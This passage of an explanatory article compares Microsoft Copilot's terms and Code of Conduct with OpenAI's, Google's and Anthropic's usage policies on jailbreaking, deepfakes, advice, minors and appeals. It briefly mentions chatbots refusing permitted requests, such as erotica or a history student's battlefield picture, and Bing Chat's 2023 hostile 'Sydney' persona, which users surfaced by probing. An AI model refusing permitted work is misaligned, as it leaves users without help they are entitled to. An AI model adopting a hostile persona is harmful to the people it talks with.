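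The sentence attracted wide notice about five months later. Around March 31, 2026, a user named lpcvoid posted a link to the terms on the technology forum Hacker News, and the post gathered more than 400 votes within hours. Windows Central's *Microsoft dismisses a trending Bing-era disclaimer* reported that the sentence spread across social media in early April. Microsoft told the magazine PCMag that the wording was "legacy language", no longer reflected how people use Copilot, and "will be altered with our next update". TweakTown's *Microsoft's Copilot terms say it's for 'entertainment purposes only'* also quoted the statement.

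Critics objected that Microsoft's contract did not match its marketing. TechRound (2026) contrasted the sentence with Microsoft's promotion of Copilot as a workplace assistant built into Windows and Microsoft 365. Office Watch wrote that the sentence contradicted years of marketing, but also pointed out that it does not apply to every Copilot user, because businesses have different terms. Office Watch blamed Microsoft for the confusion. In a separate article on the harsher clauses in the Copilot terms, it conceded that they were standard disclaimers of the kind most companies have.

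The point about businesses is correct, and Microsoft still publishes separate documentation for individuals and organizations, but the defense is weaker for home users. The third Copilot terms expressly applied to Copilot in Word, PowerPoint and Outlook.com when people used it through products such as a home Microsoft 365 subscription. Until October 2025, Microsoft was therefore describing a tool for writing documents and email as entertainment. The rewrite that added "only" also added terms for shopping and for Actions, neither of which is entertainment in the ordinary sense.

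"Legacy language" is also only a partial explanation. The wording dates from the Bing Chat launch, but Microsoft strengthened this sentence when it rewrote the entire document in October 2025.

It is unclear whether Microsoft has kept its promise to change the sentence, because the text that probably replaced the October 2025 terms has not been found. Deleting the sentence would make the contract more consistent with the advertising but would not protect users much more, because the warranty disclaimer and the damages cap do not depend on it. Microsoft also states separately in the 2025 Services Agreement that its AI services are no substitute for professional advice.

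## How the rules compare with other chatbots' policies

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, also publish lists of forbidden uses. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on November 20, 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is undated, but ConductAtlas gives its effective date as November 12, 2026. Google last modified its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) on December 17, 2024. A Google help page with almost the same name, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, explains how the company enforces the rules.

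OpenAI and Anthropic each apply one policy to everyone, including companies that build products on their models, while Microsoft has a separate code for those companies. Individuals who use Claude accept the policy as part of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), much as Copilot users accept the Code of Conduct as part of the Copilot terms. The table compares the policies and mostly omits the general contracts they belong to.

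| Question | Copilot | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | October 24, 2025 | November 20, 2026 | December 17, 2024 | November 12, 2026 |
| Does it name weapons? | No | Yes, including conventional ones | No | Yes, in detail |
| Does it name cyberattacks? | Only attacks on Copilot; the Services Agreement covers malware | Yes | Yes, including malware and phishing | Yes, in detail |
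| Does it name elections? | No | Yes; also bans political campaigning | Only deceptive claims about democratic processes | Yes, in detail |
| Sexual content about adults | Bans "adult content" | No general ban; bans sexual violence and non-consensual content | Bans explicit content, with possible exceptions | Bans explicit content, including erotic chats |
| Jailbreaking | Bans it; no exemption for research | Bans it, along with "unsolicited safety testing" | Bans it; may make exceptions for science | Bans it without prior authorization |
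| Medical, legal and financial advice | Warns against relying on Copilot for important advice | Bans tools that give others licensed advice without a professional | Bans deceptive claims of expertise | Requires review by a qualified person, and disclosure |
| Minors | Bans child sexual abuse material; minimum age usually 13 | Adds rules on dieting, dangerous challenges and roleplay | Bans content related to child sexual abuse | Bans many forms of exploitation; extra guidelines for products serving minors |
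| Biometric data | Bans identifying faces and processing other people's data | Bans face databases without consent and live identification in public | Bans use without legally required consent | Bans collection without permission |
| Deepfakes | Bans any made without permission | Bans those without consent that could pass as authentic | Bans deceptive impersonation and non-consensual intimate images | Same as Gemini; exempts disclosed parody |
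| Notice and appeal | No notice promised; appeal by form | Appeal available | Notice in the product or by email; appeal by link | May warn first; no appeal described |

### Length and detail

Copilot's seven rules take up about 325 words, and Google's policy is only slightly longer. OpenAI's prohibitions run to roughly 800 words. Anthropic's "universal" standards, which apply to every user, run to about 2,000 words, and Anthropic adds a long set of requirements for high-risk uses.

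Copilot's Code is much shorter than two of its rivals' policies. Google's policy is nearly as short as Copilot's but still specific. It names phishing, instructions for making illegal substances, and automated decisions about people's jobs or housing, and it limits several of its misinformation rules to cases where someone means to deceive. In *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google described its rewrite as a simplification with clearer examples and no new rules.

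About a third of the words in Copilot's Code concern privacy, where Microsoft is more specific than Google. The Code goes into detail on faces, biometric data and consent, but covers most dangerous requests only in general phrases about harm and illegality.

The difference matters to two people whom Copilot's Code leaves in doubt, the chemistry student asking how nerve agents work and the campaign volunteer drafting a harsh but accurate attack. OpenAI forbids developing, procuring or using weapons, and Anthropic prohibits activities such as designing, producing and deploying chemical weapons. Neither list includes explaining nerve agents for a chemistry course. OpenAI bans political campaigning, so the volunteer's attack is forbidden even if it is accurate. Anthropic bans false or misleading claims about candidates, so it allows an accurate attack if the campaign does not disguise where it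 came from. A detailed policy can be stricter than a vague one, but it lets the volunteer find out in advance what is allowed.

The newest section of OpenAI's usage policies forbids using ChatGPT's output to help train models intended as substitutes for OpenAI's own. The ban covers writing training tasks and scoring answers, even for someone who never trains the resulting model, but OpenAI still allows research, benchmarking and product development. A student may therefore ask ChatGPT to debug a small neural network, but asking Copilot for the same help would breach the British edition of Microsoft's Services Agreement. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes the section as a clarification of existing restrictions.

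Microsoft gains little coverage from being brief, because the longer policies also have catch-all rules. Companies usually defend such general rules by saying that they cover abuses nobody foresaw. For example, a ban on "otherwise" harming others needs no amendment when a new kind of scam appears. Anthropic forbids breaking any applicable law, and OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access if it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else.

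Most adults could read Copilot's Code in under two minutes, while Anthropic's universal standards would take them eight or nine. Detailed lists of rules also need more upkeep, and OpenAI has announced three revisions of its policy since the start of 2025. But Copilot's Code is short partly because Microsoft put many of its AI prohibitions in the Services Agreement, so someone who reads only the Code will miss them.

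### Pictures of other people

Of the four companies, Microsoft has the strictest rule on images of real people. A joke picture of a friend, labeled as AI-made, breaks Copilot's Code unless the friend agreed to it. OpenAI requires consent only when the use of someone's likeness "could confuse authenticity". Google bans undisclosed impersonation meant to deceive, and Anthropic exempts clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction from its impersonation rule. The other three companies would therefore probably allow the labeled picture, as long as it was neither intimate nor part of a harassment campaign.

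Microsoft's approach protects people who dislike a picture of themselves even when nobody mistakes it for real. But so many ordinary users will unknowingly break the rule that Microsoft cannot enforce it consistently.

The policies are much closer on inferring traits from people's bodies, probably because the companies drew on the same law. Anthropic forbids using biometric data to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership and the other traits in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, and lists them in the Act's order. Copilot's Code uses the same order but, unlike Anthropic and the Act, does not limit its ban to biometric data. OpenAI bans social scoring and inferring emotions at work or in education, two more practices from Article 5. These similarities support the view that European law shaped Copilot's 2025 rules.

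### Fiction, sex and violence

Copilot's Code bans "violence or gore" as subject matter. The other companies mostly restrict violent content based on its purpose or effect. Google bans content that facilitates or incites violence, and Anthropic bans promoting, trivializing or glorifying graphic violence. OpenAI forbids using its services for violence and exposing minors to graphic violent content, but it has no general rule against violent fiction for adults. A novelist who writes a gory murder scene clearly breaks only Copilot's rule. Google may also make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, while Copilot's Code has no such clause.

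Copilot's policy on sexual content is closer to the middle. Anthropic forbids even requesting a depiction of a sex act and makes no exception for literature. OpenAI has no general ban on sexual content involving adults. Microsoft bans "adult content" without defining it, so an author cannot tell whether an ordinary love scene counts.

ChatGPT may refuse to write erotica even though its usage policy does not ban it. A usage policy regulates what people do, while training and filters determine what a model produces, so a chatbot may refuse a permitted request or answer a forbidden one. Anthropic tells users that a blocked output "does not by itself indicate a violation". The Copilot terms contain no such statement, so if Microsoft blocks a history student's battlefield picture, the student cannot tell whether the request broke a rule. To learn which chatbot refuses most often, researchers would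 have to give all of them the same prompts.

### Testing a chatbot's safeguards

All four companies forbid users to get around their safeguards, but they treat researchers differently. Anthropic allows researchers to do this with prior authorization. It also permits security research on computer systems if the owners consent, and lets specialists in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards. Google may make exceptions on scientific grounds. OpenAI, by contrast, bans "unsolicited safety testing", which would probably cover repeating Kevin Liu's experiment on ChatGPT without an invitation.

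Microsoft's consumer terms don't exempt research or describe a way to ask permission. An academic who wants to test whether Copilot can still produce a hostile persona like Sydney must either avoid anything that looks like "prompt-based manipulation" or risk suspension. The public has an interest in such work, since users and journalists, not Microsoft, revealed the 2023 failures.

Of the four policies, only Anthropic's has a rule on how people treat the model itself. It forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior". Kevin Roose's questions to Bing Chat would be unlikely to break this rule, because they were probing rather than cruel.

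### Advice and young users

A person can ask ChatGPT about a rash without breaking OpenAI's rules, but can't build an app on OpenAI's models that diagnoses other people's rashes unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review medical, legal or financial recommendations before they reach an individual who might rely on them, and that individual must be told that AI was involved. Anthropic explained in an August 2025 update that these requirements apply to output for consumers, not to dealings between businesses. The policy exempts general information and help understanding a diagnosis a professional has already given, but does not expressly exempt people who ask about their own symptoms.

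Microsoft's rules for Copilot, by contrast, have no special provision on professional advice. Microsoft instead warns users not to rely on Copilot for anything important. Users are free to ask for such advice, but they bear any loss if the answer is wrong.

OpenAI has the most detailed rules on teenagers, including bans on promoting unhealthy dieting to them and on shaming their appearance. These rules mainly restrict adults and developers. Teenagers' own protection depends more on product settings, and OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* lists examples such as a filter for explicit search results, which is on by default, and infinite scrolling, which is off. In the Copilot terms, Microsoft similarly says it may limit features for anyone under 18, but it does not specify which.

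### Notice, appeals and disclaimers

Google explains its enforcement procedure best. Once it confirms a violation, it notifies the user in the product or by email, and any notice of a restriction includes an appeal link. Google warns that repeated violations may lead to restrictions, which can extend to the user's whole Google account. Microsoft can also close an entire account, but it does not promise to notify the user.

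OpenAI offers an appeal and promises to "work to make things right" if it made a mistake. None of the four companies commits in its policy to publishing how many users it restricts or how many appeals succeed, though a company may release such figures elsewhere.

Microsoft does better on giving notice of new rules. It promises to post changes to the Copilot terms at least 30 days before they take effect, except in rare urgent cases. OpenAI also gave 30 days' notice of its latest revision, announced on October 21, 2026. It also keeps a dated list of changes going back to February 2021, which makes its history much easier to follow than Microsoft's mostly undated archive.

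Microsoft's reliability disclaimer differs from its rivals' more in wording than in effect. According to *Microsoft says Copilot isn't just 'for entertainment purposes'*, a Business Insider article reposted by 1001rss, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, which develops Grok, do not use the phrase "entertainment purposes" in their terms but use similar language to avoid liability. The article also quotes Shriram Krishnamurthi, a computer scientist at Brown University, who saw odd terms of service as useful to Microsoft rather than a mistake. People who switch chatbots because of the phrase are unlikely to gain much legal protection.

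### What Microsoft tells businesses

Microsoft's Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct sets detailed rules for companies that build applications on its AI services. Microsoft merged three older codes into it in February 2025 and released version 2.0 on April 1, 2025. Microsoft may have revised the text since, because the related contracts keep changing. SAMexpert (2026), a licensing consultancy, reported that the June 2026 terms applied the code to every model that customers deploy through Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications. It also reported that Microsoft made explicit in July that this includes other companies' models. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) records another clarification of its responsible-use terms on November 15, 2026.

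Version 2.0 prohibits two of the harms missing from Copilot's Code: deceptive content about "election integrity, or civic participation" and support for malware campaigns, with examples such as denial-of-service attacks. It has no section on weapons. It also explains terms that Copilot's Code leaves consumers to interpret. For instance, it lists protected traits under hate speech and includes suggestive and fetish material in sexually explicit content.

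Microsoft says it designed its business code to fit new AI regulations and gives the EU's AI Act as its example. This is the most direct evidence of the Act's influence on Microsoft's rules, although it doesn't concern Copilot's Code. The business code's rule on exploiting vulnerable people also keeps the Act's conditions, which Copilot's Code lacks. Some difference in length makes sense because business customers have lawyers who can work through the longer version, but Microsoft could easily add a few definitions to Copilot's Code because it has already written them.

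The rules on chatbots are more relevant to the Sydney episode. Businesses may not use Microsoft's services to create erotic or romantic chatbots, so a company that deliberately built one to declare its love for users would break the code. The *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service*, an older code for businesses using OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, also barred chatbots "used for companionship purposes". Version 2.0 no longer mentions companionship, and the October 2025 Copilot terms describe Copilot as "your personal AI companion".

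The same older business code required chatbots that claimed special wisdom or insight to be clearly labeled "for entertainment purposes only", the same words that the October 2025 terms use for Copilot. In that code, the phrase was a warning not to take the chatbots' claims seriously, so it is an odd choice for an assistant that the company recommends for everyday work.

Microsoft also gives businesses duties concerning the product itself, as well as its users. They must test their applications continuously, put strong technical controls on inputs and outputs, and disclose when AI generated something. If an application acts with little human intervention, they must let people monitor it and step in, especially before irreversible actions, and have a way to remedy failures. Copilot also carries out tasks for people, and Microsoft may well apply similar standards to it internally. But in the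 Copilot terms, Microsoft promises consumers none of these safeguards and makes them solely responsible for the results.
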